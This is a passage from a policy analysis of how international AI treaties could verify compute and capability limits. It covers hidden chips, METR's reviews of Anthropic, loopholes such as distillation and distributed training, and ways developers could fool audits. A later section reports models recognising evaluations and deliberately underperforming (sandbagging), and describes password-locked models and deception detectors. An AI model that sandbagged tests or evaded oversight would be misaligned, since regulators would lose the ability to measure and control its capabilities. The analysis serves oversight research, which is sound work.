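| 10^24 FLOP | 117 days | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.2 years | 117 days | 12 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320 years | 32 years | 3.2 years |

The smallest site that satellites are known to find reliably could therefore pass 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours. A site one-tenth that size, with 1,000 chips, could do it in 12 days, and satellites would probably miss it. A container of 100 chips could do it in four months. These times optimistically assume that the violator's chips run at their full 16-bit speed. At 40% of that speed, a run would take about two and a half times as long, but 1,000 chips would still finish within a month.

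Scher and colleagues intend a forbidden training run to take two years on 16 chips. For it to take two years on 10,000 chips, the limit would have to be about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is more compute than was used for Grok 4, the largest training run known by mid-2026. A treaty that relied on satellites alone would therefore permit almost every model trained so far.

Verifying a limit of 10^24 FLOP has to depend on chip tracking, sales records, informants and spies, because a training run that breaks the limit can fit in an ordinary-looking building. These sources might work well together, but they could not show that a country has no hidden site with a few hundred chips. A limit of 10^27 FLOP is much easier to verify, since even 10,000 hidden chips would need more than three years to reach it. Drafters who lower the limit to cover more dangerous systems therefore lose the ability to check compliance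 from outside, and they would be pushed to lower it further every year as the compute needed to train such systems falls.

### Checking what known chips are doing

Even when inspectors know where a country's chips are, they have to tell permitted work, such as serving an existing model, from forbidden training. They need to do this almost continuously, because a data centre with 100,000 H100s can pass 10^24 FLOP within hours of switching to training. Scher and colleagues propose first gathering the chips into declared facilities, for example ones that inspectors can reach within 12 hours from an international airport. Any run above the monitored threshold would need written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors.

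Koopmanschap and Barten describe several layers of monitoring inside such a facility. Tamper-proof cameras watch the equipment, and meters outside the chips measure power and network traffic. Inspectors can also rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner described it truthfully. If doubts remain, they can switch off the chips they cannot verify, or the whole facility. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be enough because complete shutdown always works. But they considered only technical feasibility, and a government might refuse to let foreign inspectors turn off a data centre that its hospitals and banks depend on.

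Less disruptive methods are mostly unfinished. Ansari rated 20 hardware-level methods for governing compute on a scale from deployable to speculative. Cloud companies' billing records are usable now because they already show which chips a customer used and for how long. Software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic has reached 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But researchers measured that accuracy in cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an owner who disguises the training.

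Governments that distrust each other would get the most from a meter inside the chip that counts its operations. Ansari describes several designs. One scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which disables part of it when its licence runs out. Another puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case, where it monitors everything that enters and leaves the chip. A cheaper option is to reuse the performance counters already in the H100, but these are meant for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's software.

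Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such a meter, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have one. Governments that began now would therefore wait five and a half to eight years. A training limit with a hundredfold margin may last only one to four years unless progress in methods slows, so the meter could arrive after the limit it was meant to enforce had become useless.

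### What a capability inspector needs

To check compliance with a capability line, inspectors have to obtain every model that might be over it. Companies use their best models internally before release, so access to released products is not enough. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that model tests cannot work when development is entirely secret, because inspectors would have no model to test. To find out that a model exists, they would usually have to find the chips that trained it. A capability line between rivals therefore requires much of the same inspection as an input line, at least when searching for undeclared sites.

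A finished model is also easier to hide than the equipment that made it. Even Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 1,500 gigabytes, fits on a single hard drive.

The inspector would also need to be skilled at eliciting a model's capabilities. Changing the token budget alone produced a sevenfold difference in results on AISI's cyber tasks, so an inspector would need a lot of computing power and probably the developer's own tools. The inspector would also need versions of the model without its safeguards, since a refusal is little evidence of what the model could do. Even then, a low score would not prove that the model lacks a capability. Scher reports that nobody can currently put an upper bound on what a model can do.

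Finally, the inspector has to know that the tested model is the one in use. A developer could hand over an older version, or keep training after the test. A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights can show that two files are identical, but inspectors would still have to confirm which file the data centre's chips are running. Scher finds that having the chips attest to this themselves would be difficult with current systems, because the software and hardware are proprietary. The closest precedent is the copy protection on films and software, which has a poor record.

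### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The closest example of this kind of access is METR's work at Anthropic in 2026. METR is a nonprofit that Anthropic invited in, so the arrangement was much friendlier than an inspection between rival states would be.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the company's evidence inadequate, partly because the argument relied on a small staff survey that provided little information about the overall risk. It agreed because of evidence from outside the company's report, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field. An inspector judging an unreleased model would have no such public record to use.

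In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the danger that Anthropic's models might act against their developers' wishes. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited.

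METR had far more access for an assessment that it published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw performance data for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

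METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

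With better access, METR therefore made a better-informed judgement but could show others less evidence for it. A treaty inspector would face the same problem. A government may accept its own inspector's word, but it has to persuade its allies and its public before it accuses another country of a violation.

### A line at a factor of two

A treaty might use a capability threshold like Anthropic's for automated research, which is a doubling of the normal rate of progress. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI below that level. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was only slightly under twice the normal rate, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator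 implied an acceleration of 1.97 times.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR's later analysis of benchmark scores gave an estimate of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

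After eleven weeks inside a cooperative company, a capable team could not say with confidence whether the company had met the threshold. This uncertainty was tolerable because meeting the threshold led only to stronger precautions, and Anthropic soon announced that it had met the threshold anyway. If the same threshold decided whether a country had to close its leading laboratory, that country would cite the 1.4 figure and its rival would cite the 2.8 figure.

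An international authority could reduce the dispute by fixing the method of calculation in advance. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for this. She argues that plans to "verify" and "audit" AI companies assume standard claims that an auditor can confirm or refute. But companies rarely make such claims, she argues, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Her objection is strongest for the risk of losing control and matters less for something like a simulated cyberattack, where the result is whether the model takes over the network.

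### Independence and staff

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot restrain Anthropic because it lacks independence and staff, and because Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

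A treaty could give inspectors a legal right of access, but finding enough inspectors might be harder. METR spent about 27 person-weeks over eleven weeks answering one question about one company. A treaty body that did the same for ten companies and three types of danger every quarter would need roughly 65 full-time evaluators. That is a small number for an international agency, but few people have the necessary skills, and AI companies also want to hire them.

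METR has applied the method to more than one company. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report notes otherwise, the redacted information was not important to its conclusions. However, all four companies are American and took part voluntarily.

### What would rival states have to reveal?

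Input inspections require a country to disclose where its chips are, how many it has and roughly what they are doing. This information is sensitive because an enemy could use it to target data centres. Scher and colleagues count this vulnerability as an advantage, because the threat of attack would discourage a country from breaking the treaty. The START I treaty of 1991 is a precedent for such disclosures. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons and carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years, in which inspectors could count missiles without learning how to build them.

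Checking compliance without revealing know-how is harder when the inspector examines a model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. The company therefore let a trusted outsider see the evidence and publish conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

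That solution depends on METR not being a competitor. If the United States and China inspected each other, the inspector would work for the rival developer from which the redactions are meant to hide information. Chinese testers who examined an American model without its safeguards would learn what it could do and, if it was good at cyberattacks, could use it as a weapon during the test. The host could keep the model on an isolated network and record every request, but it would then learn the inspectors' test questions and could train the next model to fail them.

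The draft treaty has a version of this problem even though it is based on inputs. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the technical body would see all the training code and data. Scher and colleagues propose supervising and logging this access and forbidding inspectors to remove any storage device. But Scher observes that the secret behind a better algorithm is often a small piece of knowledge, which an inspector could remember. The exposure is less serious than under a capability line because these runs are well below the frontier. Above the strict threshold, an inspector needs only to establish that a run is happening, not how good the model is.

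A neutral testing body would help, and so would automated tests that report only whether a model passed. But both states would have to trust the staff or the software, and neither state could fully check them without seeing the information they are meant to keep secret.

### Auditing how companies divide their compute

Some proposals call for verifying more than the number of chips but less than a model's abilities. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing AI development by limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. The company could use the rest to serve customers or do safety research, so it would not have to turn off any chips.

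Each company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, which chips it used, for how long, and with what code, data or model. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into categories. Research would count as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In one example, a slowdown cuts capabilities research from 66% to 20% of a company's compute and raises the share for customers to 51%.

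The company would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from the work that it classed as harmless, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a share x of that compute really went to capabilities research, the chance that at least one such project appears in the sample is:

1 − (1 − x)^30

With 10% of the compute misclassified, the chance is 96%. With 2% misclassified, it is 45% for one report and 97% over six consecutive reports. Readers would still have to recognise from a project's description that it was misclassified.

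Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method would fail against a company that wanted to cheat, but they argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%, even under considerable pressure. That figure is an estimate for a proposed system and has not yet been confirmed by a real audit. Some records would also be incomplete, because some customers' contracts forbid the company to store their conversations. For those conversations, auditors would see the number of tokens but not the text.

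An error of 6% hardly matters for cutting capabilities research from 66% of compute to 20%, but it matters much more for a ban. If the error is a share of total compute, a company with 100,000 H100s could misuse the equivalent of 6,000 without detection. At the speed assumed for hidden sites, 6,000 chips would exceed 10^24 FLOP in about two days and 10^26 in a little over six months. A compute audit could therefore support an agreement to slow down, or a very high training limit, but it could not enforce a low limit.

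The audit also covers only companies that take part. Dean and Larsen warn that executives could deceive the auditor, and that there could be conspiracies the executives don't know about. They propose attaching legal liability to the reports, starting with the plans that California's SB 53 already requires. If states were checking each other, a government might also help its own company cheat.

### Verifying limits on research

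The draft treaty's ban on research into better methods may be its hardest rule to verify. Scher cites an earlier study of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s. A cluster of eight H100s is half the size of the smallest cluster the draft treaty would monitor. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

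Other features of the work make it easier to police. Researchers eventually need large runs to tell which ideas are worth keeping. Probably only tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier. If governments criminalized the research, most of these people would stop and investors would leave. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

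Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising against secret projects. Both are ready to use. A US programme for reporting financial fraud gives informants 10% to 30% of the money that regulators collect, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could also offer asylum to informants and their families. International inspectors might also search suspected sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand such an inspection, but none ever has.

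At known AI companies, full-time auditors could work on site, as inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could also read all of a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect the company's other secrets. Nobody must be able to fool the AI system, and foreign inspectors would need proof that it had seen all the code.

Reviewing the code run on large, monitored clusters is a particularly useful check on secret research. A secret group might invent a better method on a few hidden chips, but it would want a much larger cluster to train a powerful model. If inspectors review the code for every declared run and reject unfamiliar methods, the group cannot use its discovery on the monitored clusters. It could still use it on hidden chips, so the check's effectiveness depends on how well inspectors can find those chips.

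AI that can do research would make compliance harder to check. At present, a secret project needs rare experts, who can talk to journalists, defect or boast. Scher argues that once models can replace them, a project will need only compute, and the most effective sources of information will disappear. The draft treaty is meant to prevent this by stopping such models from being built, but any that already exist when it takes effect could keep working at a site inspectors haven't found.

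Research limits also create a risk of government abuse that chip counts mostly avoid. To enforce them, governments would interview scientists under legal threat, monitor their computers and review their papers before publication. Scher warns that officials could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A government that already watches its citizens closely would find the limits easy to enforce at home, but its rivals would have little reason to believe its reports of the results.

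## How can each kind of line be gamed?

A developer games a rule by following its wording while defeating its purpose. Concealment, by contrast, means breaking the rule and hiding the evidence, as a country with a secret data centre would. Inspectors can act on a concealed violation once they find it, but even with full access they can do nothing about gaming until someone changes the rule.

Drafters can often close a loophole so that developers who want to evade a limit must break the rules and hide it. For example, if a treaty limits only the size of each computing cluster, a developer can legally get around the limit by training one model on many small clusters. Treating clusters that work on the same task as one cluster would make this illegal, but the change helps only if inspectors can tell that the clusters are working together.

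### Four loopholes in compute thresholds

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and the 2023 US executive order. It describes four ways to get a more capable model without using more of the compute that a threshold counts.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A measurable general improvement once it reaches about 14.4% of the original training compute | Count fine-tuning above 15% |
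| Reusing a model, for example by distillation | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Assume a saving of up to 10 times |
| Expanding a trained model and training it further | 20% to 76% less training compute | Adjust the total by the same amount |
| Using more inference compute | About 100 times less training compute, in return for 100 to 1,000 times more inference | Take inference into account |

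These figures are rough because they come from experiments designed for other purposes, but a factor of 10 or 100 is large compared with the hundredfold margin a treaty might leave below a dangerous level.

A developer could use fine-tuning to exploit such a loophole. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the developer could train a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then fine-tune it on general data with another 8 × 10^25. The total is well over the threshold, but neither stage crosses it alone. Unlike the AI Act, the US order did not specify whether to add the two stages together.

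Pistillo and Villalobos do not want regulators to count all fine-tuning, because it is so common. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, lists more than a million, including over 80,000 versions of Meta's Llama. They therefore looked for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably improves a model in general. They took a 2% fall in loss as the smallest change that stands out from random variation, and used a scaling law to calculate the compute it requires:

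0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144, or 14.4% more compute

This calculation assumes that the extra training works like more pre-training, but reasoning training can improve a model much more per operation. A 15% rule would probably not have covered the training that turned GPT-4o into o1. For a reservation, a fixed limit like the 10^23 FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is safer.

The draft treaty also has a gap, because its article on training applies the limit to each post-training run without stating that successive runs on the same model count together. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning "in the aggregate", and similar wording in the treaty would close the gap. Inspectors would probably notice a series of large runs anyway, because each run above 10^22 FLOP needs their approval.

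### Distillation and other reuse

Distillation is harder to correct for because the compute it saves varies so much. In one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 2.5 times less compute. MiniMA used 50 times less compute than the Llama model it was distilled from.

Suppose a treaty sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP and counts every distilled model at 10 times its training compute. A student trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP then counts as 2 × 10^24 and is illegal, even if distillation reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 2.5 and the model is equivalent to one trained with 5 × 10^23 without distillation. A student trained with 5 × 10^22 FLOP counts as 5 × 10^23 and is legal, even if the factor is 50 and the model is equivalent to one trained with 2.5 × 10^24. Aguirre's rule of adding the teacher's compute to the student's would avoid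 the multiplier, if the developer knew the teacher's training compute.

The draft treaty would also let the technical body leave distillation from powerful models off its list of approved techniques, although the list covers only runs above 10^22 FLOP.

Developers can also make new models from existing ones with almost no training. Dean Ball's article in Hyperdimensional describes how the Japanese company Sakana AI merged existing open models into one that scored better than any of its components. It is unclear how widely merging works, but it would barely count toward a compute limit.

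A better counting rule cannot change the fact that a distilled student learns abilities someone else has already trained into the teacher. But the student seldom surpasses its teacher by much, although Pistillo and Villalobos describe a related technique, kickstarting, that allows it to. Distillation is therefore a serious weakness in a treaty meant to stop existing dangerous skills from spreading. It matters less in a treaty meant to prevent a system more capable than any that exists, as long as outsiders cannot train on the outputs of the international body's own model. Restricting access to those outputs would probably help more than any multiplier.

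### Favourable counting rules

A developer can also reduce its declared total by choosing how to count operations. Scher and colleagues guard against this by counting operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. This stops a developer from lowering its total by converting operations below 16 bits to their 16-bit equivalent, or by leaving operations above 16 bits unconverted.

The treaty counts either a run's raw operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is larger. It therefore forbids a run of 1.6 × 10^24 8-bit operations, even though the 16-bit equivalent is 8 × 10^23, which is below the strict threshold. It also forbids a run of 8 × 10^23 32-bit operations, because the 16-bit equivalent is 1.6 × 10^24.

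In reinforcement learning, the model first generates many attempts and then learns from the best. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that INTELLECT-2 used four times as much compute to generate attempts as to train on them. A developer that classed the attempts as inference would report only a fifth of the total. The draft treaty counts reinforcement learning as training, which seems to include the attempts, but the text should make this explicit.

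Small differences in wording can also matter in equipment rules. As Ansari notes, the US order's reporting rule covered clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations per second and a network speed of 100 gigabits per second, so an owner could avoid it by staying under either. The draft treaty sets limits on speed and memory and covers a cluster that exceeds either one.

Developers could also exploit exemptions. Under the draft treaty, the technical body may allow training above the strict threshold for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, which would give a developer a reason to describe a general model as a medical one. The drafters could require evidence that an exempt model is useless for other tasks, but that would add a capability test to the rule.

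Careful drafting can solve most of these problems, but it cannot ensure that developers report accurate figures. Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on developers to report their own compute, without an independent technical check.

### Training spread over small clusters

Spreading training over several sites could help a developer stay below a limit on cluster size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of replacing one site of 100,000 H100s with 20 sites of 5,000, which would force inspectors to watch much smaller facilities. Companies also have legitimate reasons to spread training out, mainly the difficulty of getting enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres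 apart.

Spreading training across sites used to require fast links because the chips had to exchange results constantly. Newer methods need far less communication. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), start-ups have trained models with about 10 billion weights on chips on different continents, using ordinary internet connections.

These projects are still small. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used for the largest frontier models. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up before 2030. It considers training at frontier scale over the internet technically feasible, but expects the small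 companies and volunteers involved to struggle to gather enough chips.

These projects do not need to reach the frontier to exceed a low limit. The largest was already within a factor of two of 10^24 FLOP. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, once had enough computing power to perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, although its ordinary computers would have been less suited to training AI.

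A rich developer that was determined to evade a treaty could do more. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled such a developer using only clusters below the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Rahman works at the same institute as Scher and colleagues. The model discounts the compute for two kinds of waste:

useful compute = operations performed × efficiency of spread training × efficiency of the model's size

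The last factor is needed because small sites have little memory, which pushes the developer toward training a model that is too small for the amount of compute. The main estimates are:

| Compute limit passed | Cost of hardware | Equivalent compute in an efficient, centralised run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

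At 10^24 FLOP, this adds little to what Scher and colleagues already concede, since a single unmonitored cluster could reach that total in about two years. The waste grows quickly with scale. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP costs more than 120 times as much but yields only about three times as much useful compute. Billions of dollars in chip purchases would also be hard to hide in a market economy.

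The larger estimates are uncertain. The biggest published run that used the main technique took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and Rahman extrapolates to as many as 250 times more sites than researchers have tested. Rahman also assumes that the developer has plenty of good data and up to two years to train.

The two years depend on the treaty itself. Slower progress makes longer runs worthwhile, and Rahman calculates the limit as:

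longest worthwhile run in years = 1 ÷ (growth in hardware efficiency + growth in efficiency of methods + growth in spending)

The answer is about four and a half months at today's growth rates, or about two years if a treaty slowed progress as much as Rahman assumes. A successful treaty would therefore give an evader more time to finish a forbidden run.

### Limits on memory and links

The draft treaty already bans spreading a forbidden run over small clusters. The FLOP limit applies to the whole run wherever it takes place, and chips count as one cluster if their owner networks them to work on the same task. Governments also may not break up clusters to avoid declaring them. The limits on memory and links are meant to make it harder to spread a run illegally.

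The link limit is now less effective because the newer methods can work over connections hundreds of times slower than its 25 gigabits per second. Lowering the limit that far would cover ordinary home internet. The rule about working on the same task still applies, but inspectors would have to prove what the machines were doing.

The memory limit, which Rahman recommended adding, is more useful. It forces an evader to either train a smaller model for longer than is efficient or split a larger one between sites, both of which waste compute. Rahman estimates that the limit would require about five times as many sites for the same model quality and raise the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP by roughly half. It would not change the estimate for 10^24 FLOP, because the cheapest arrangement at that scale already complies.

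Barnett suggests that internet providers could also look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, though a competent adversary might disguise them. Rahman thinks this would be nearly useless because the traffic is encrypted and no heavier than a household's. He has more confidence in chip registries and in whistleblowers, since more sites need more staff. But whistleblower schemes work much better against companies than against governments. The remaining weakness is therefore detection, which further rules on cluster size would do little to improve.

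### Weak and convenient tests

Under a capability line, a developer can influence the test results without breaking any rule about what it may build. The simplest way is weak elicitation, such as giving the model only basic tools or too few tokens.

Outside testers can underestimate a model's capability by accident. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's safeguards blocked some of their prompts when they tested the public versions of Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered these prompts instead, and testers could discover the switch only by searching the logs. Through the programming interface, testers got a refusal and could either count it as a failure or send the prompt to the older model. Each of these outcomes can make Fable 5 look less capable than it is.

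A treaty can partly address this by setting the tools, the budget and the number of attempts in advance, and by giving testers a version of the model without safeguards. This minimum standard would need frequent revision as tools improve.

Under a capability limit, a developer that wanted to keep its model would train it to fail the kinds of question on the test while leaving similar abilities intact. Training to the test usually means practising on the questions to raise the score, but here that would only make the model look more dangerous than it is.

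Secret questions help against both problems. Esposito and Zhang recommend a protected pool of questions, with public rules for how the test works. They also argue that private test makers invest too little because they receive only part of a good test's benefit to society. An international authority would have to pay for much of this work itself.

Late and vague thresholds are easier to fix. A company that sets its threshold after seeing a model's results can put it just beyond those results, and one that uses words such as "significant" can decide later what they mean. In its report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic changed its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic was candid about its greater uncertainty, but rival governments could argue indefinitely over a line between those two terms. A treaty could require everyone to agree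 on the test and pass mark before training starts. That would stop convenient revisions, but it would also prevent the authority from expanding the test to cover a danger it discovers during testing.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project with researchers from AISI, measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use, and asked each model which kind it was reading.

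The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that scores 0.89 rates a random test as more test-like than a random real record 89% of the time. The newest model did best in each of the three families of closed models. Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, which does not show that they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

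Developers' reports suggest that models often consider whether they are being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 said it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that, partly because of test awareness, seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings.

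For a capability line, a model's awareness that it is being tested matters mainly if it leads to *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. A model that takes over a simulated network has shown that it can do so, whether or not it knew the network was simulated. A failure is less informative, because the model may have lacked the ability or held back. Test awareness therefore weakens a finding that a model falls below the line, which is the result a developer under a reservation most wants.

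Researchers study sandbagging with *password-locked* models, which they train to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes attempts to recover hidden abilities through prompting and further training, and to detect deception from a model's written reasoning or internal activity. Detectors that read internal activity work better on some models than on others and perform poorly on kinds of deception they were not built for. If Forkast is right that Astra's reasoning is harder to follow than that of earlier models, checks on written reasoning may also become less useful.

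A treaty can forbid developers from training models to underperform on tests, although developers could hide it, but a ban can't deter underperformance that nobody intended. Inspectors could require further training on the tested skill before accepting a low score, but they would need access to the weights, and the training might create the forbidden capability. No rule can fully fix this weakness until researchers can reliably tell whether a model with a low score lacks the skill or is underperforming.

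### What does each line reward?

An input line rewards developers for getting more capability from less compute, and Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that they want to do this anyway. Ball cites a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 about a year later with roughly an eighteenth as many weights. A developer can therefore get under a compute limit without trying to evade it, and an authority cannot identify the improvement as misconduct. These efficiency gains also spread to other developers when employees change jobs or publish.

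A capability line gives developers a reason not to test thoroughly. Suppose a company suspects that its model is over the line, and the treaty allows any model until a test shows that it is dangerous. If the company tests harder and finds nothing, it gains nothing, because the model was already legal, but if it finds the dangerous capability, it loses the model. The company therefore has an incentive to run only the minimum test and avoid trying better tools.

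The treaty could put the burden of proof on the developer, so that an untested model counts as over the line. The developer would then have to test, but it would still benefit if the test missed the capability. An independent tester with a fixed minimum budget would remove much of that advantage. Testers would also need to keep their funding and access after finding a dangerous capability, or they too would have a reason not to look for one.

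An input line encourages developers to improve their methods, which makes the line less safe over time, but researchers can measure that progress and leave a margin for it. A capability line encourages developers not to find out what their systems can do, and the authority cannot set a margin for abilities that nobody has looked for. Developers that fear the danger themselves would still test carefully, as some do now without a treaty, but a reservation would also have to work for those that don't.

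### How quickly can drafters close a loophole?

Developers will find gaps that the drafters missed, so the rules' effectiveness depends heavily on how fast the parties can amend them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body change the FLOP limits, the definition of a cluster or the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would start with only the United States and China as members, and either could veto the change.

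This would work well for a disputed counting rule, which one sentence can settle and which would burden both countries about equally. It would work less well if the loophole benefited one of them. If Chinese developers relied more on distillation, for example, China could veto a strict rule on it, and the United States could do the same for a technique that its own companies used. Many training runs could also finish within the 30 days, so the treaty would need to specify what happens to a model that was legal when its developer started training it.

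## Can the two kinds of line be combined?

A compute limit is easy to apply before training starts, but it misses small models that are dangerous. Capability limits track the danger more closely but are hard to apply until the model exists. Several laws and proposals combine the two, and each limit is meant to make up for the other's weakness. The result depends largely on what happens when a developer exceeds only one of them.

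### Different jobs for different thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses each kind of threshold for a different purpose. A compute threshold is an initial filter to identify models for closer attention. A capability threshold is the main trigger for extra safety measures, because capabilities are a better guide to risk than compute. A risk threshold is in theory the best basis for a decision, but estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be used alone.

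Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to choose capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then work out how a model could cause harm, identify the capabilities that would push the risk over the limit, and test for those.

In this scheme, a company that crosses a threshold adds safeguards and carries on. The scheme fits poorly with a reservation because the capability test comes after the compute filter, when the developer has already trained at least part of the model. To stop a dangerous model from existing, the decision has to rest on the compute threshold alone. Koessler and colleagues think compute thresholds are unfit for that, because the amount of compute is too weak a guide to whether a risk is acceptable. Their scheme still works for smaller training runs, where a late test result does less damage.

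It also matters whether a treaty reserves work that crosses either line or only work that crosses both. Suppose a compute limit misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly closes off 40% of harmless ones, while a capability test misses 30% and wrongly closes off 10%. If the errors are independent, the results are:

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models closed off |
|---|---|---|
| Compute limit alone | 20% | 40% |
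| Capability test alone | 30% | 10% |
| Reserve if a model crosses either line | 6% | 46% |
| Reserve only if it crosses both | 44% | 4% |

These numbers are invented, and real errors would not be fully independent, since a secret model escapes both lines. But the example still shows that a combination cannot reduce both kinds of error. A compute filter followed by a capability test reserves only models that cross both lines, so it spares nearly all harmless models but misses many dangerous ones. That is reasonable for a reporting duty. Someone who fears a single catastrophic model would prefer to reserve anything that crosses either line and accept that this would include a larger number of harmless models.

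### The EU's presumption

The European Union's AI Act formally draws its line on capability and uses compute as evidence. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the European Commission's online text of the provision, sets out when a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer. Together with the Commission's guidelines, it creates three steps:

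1. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Commission presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk.
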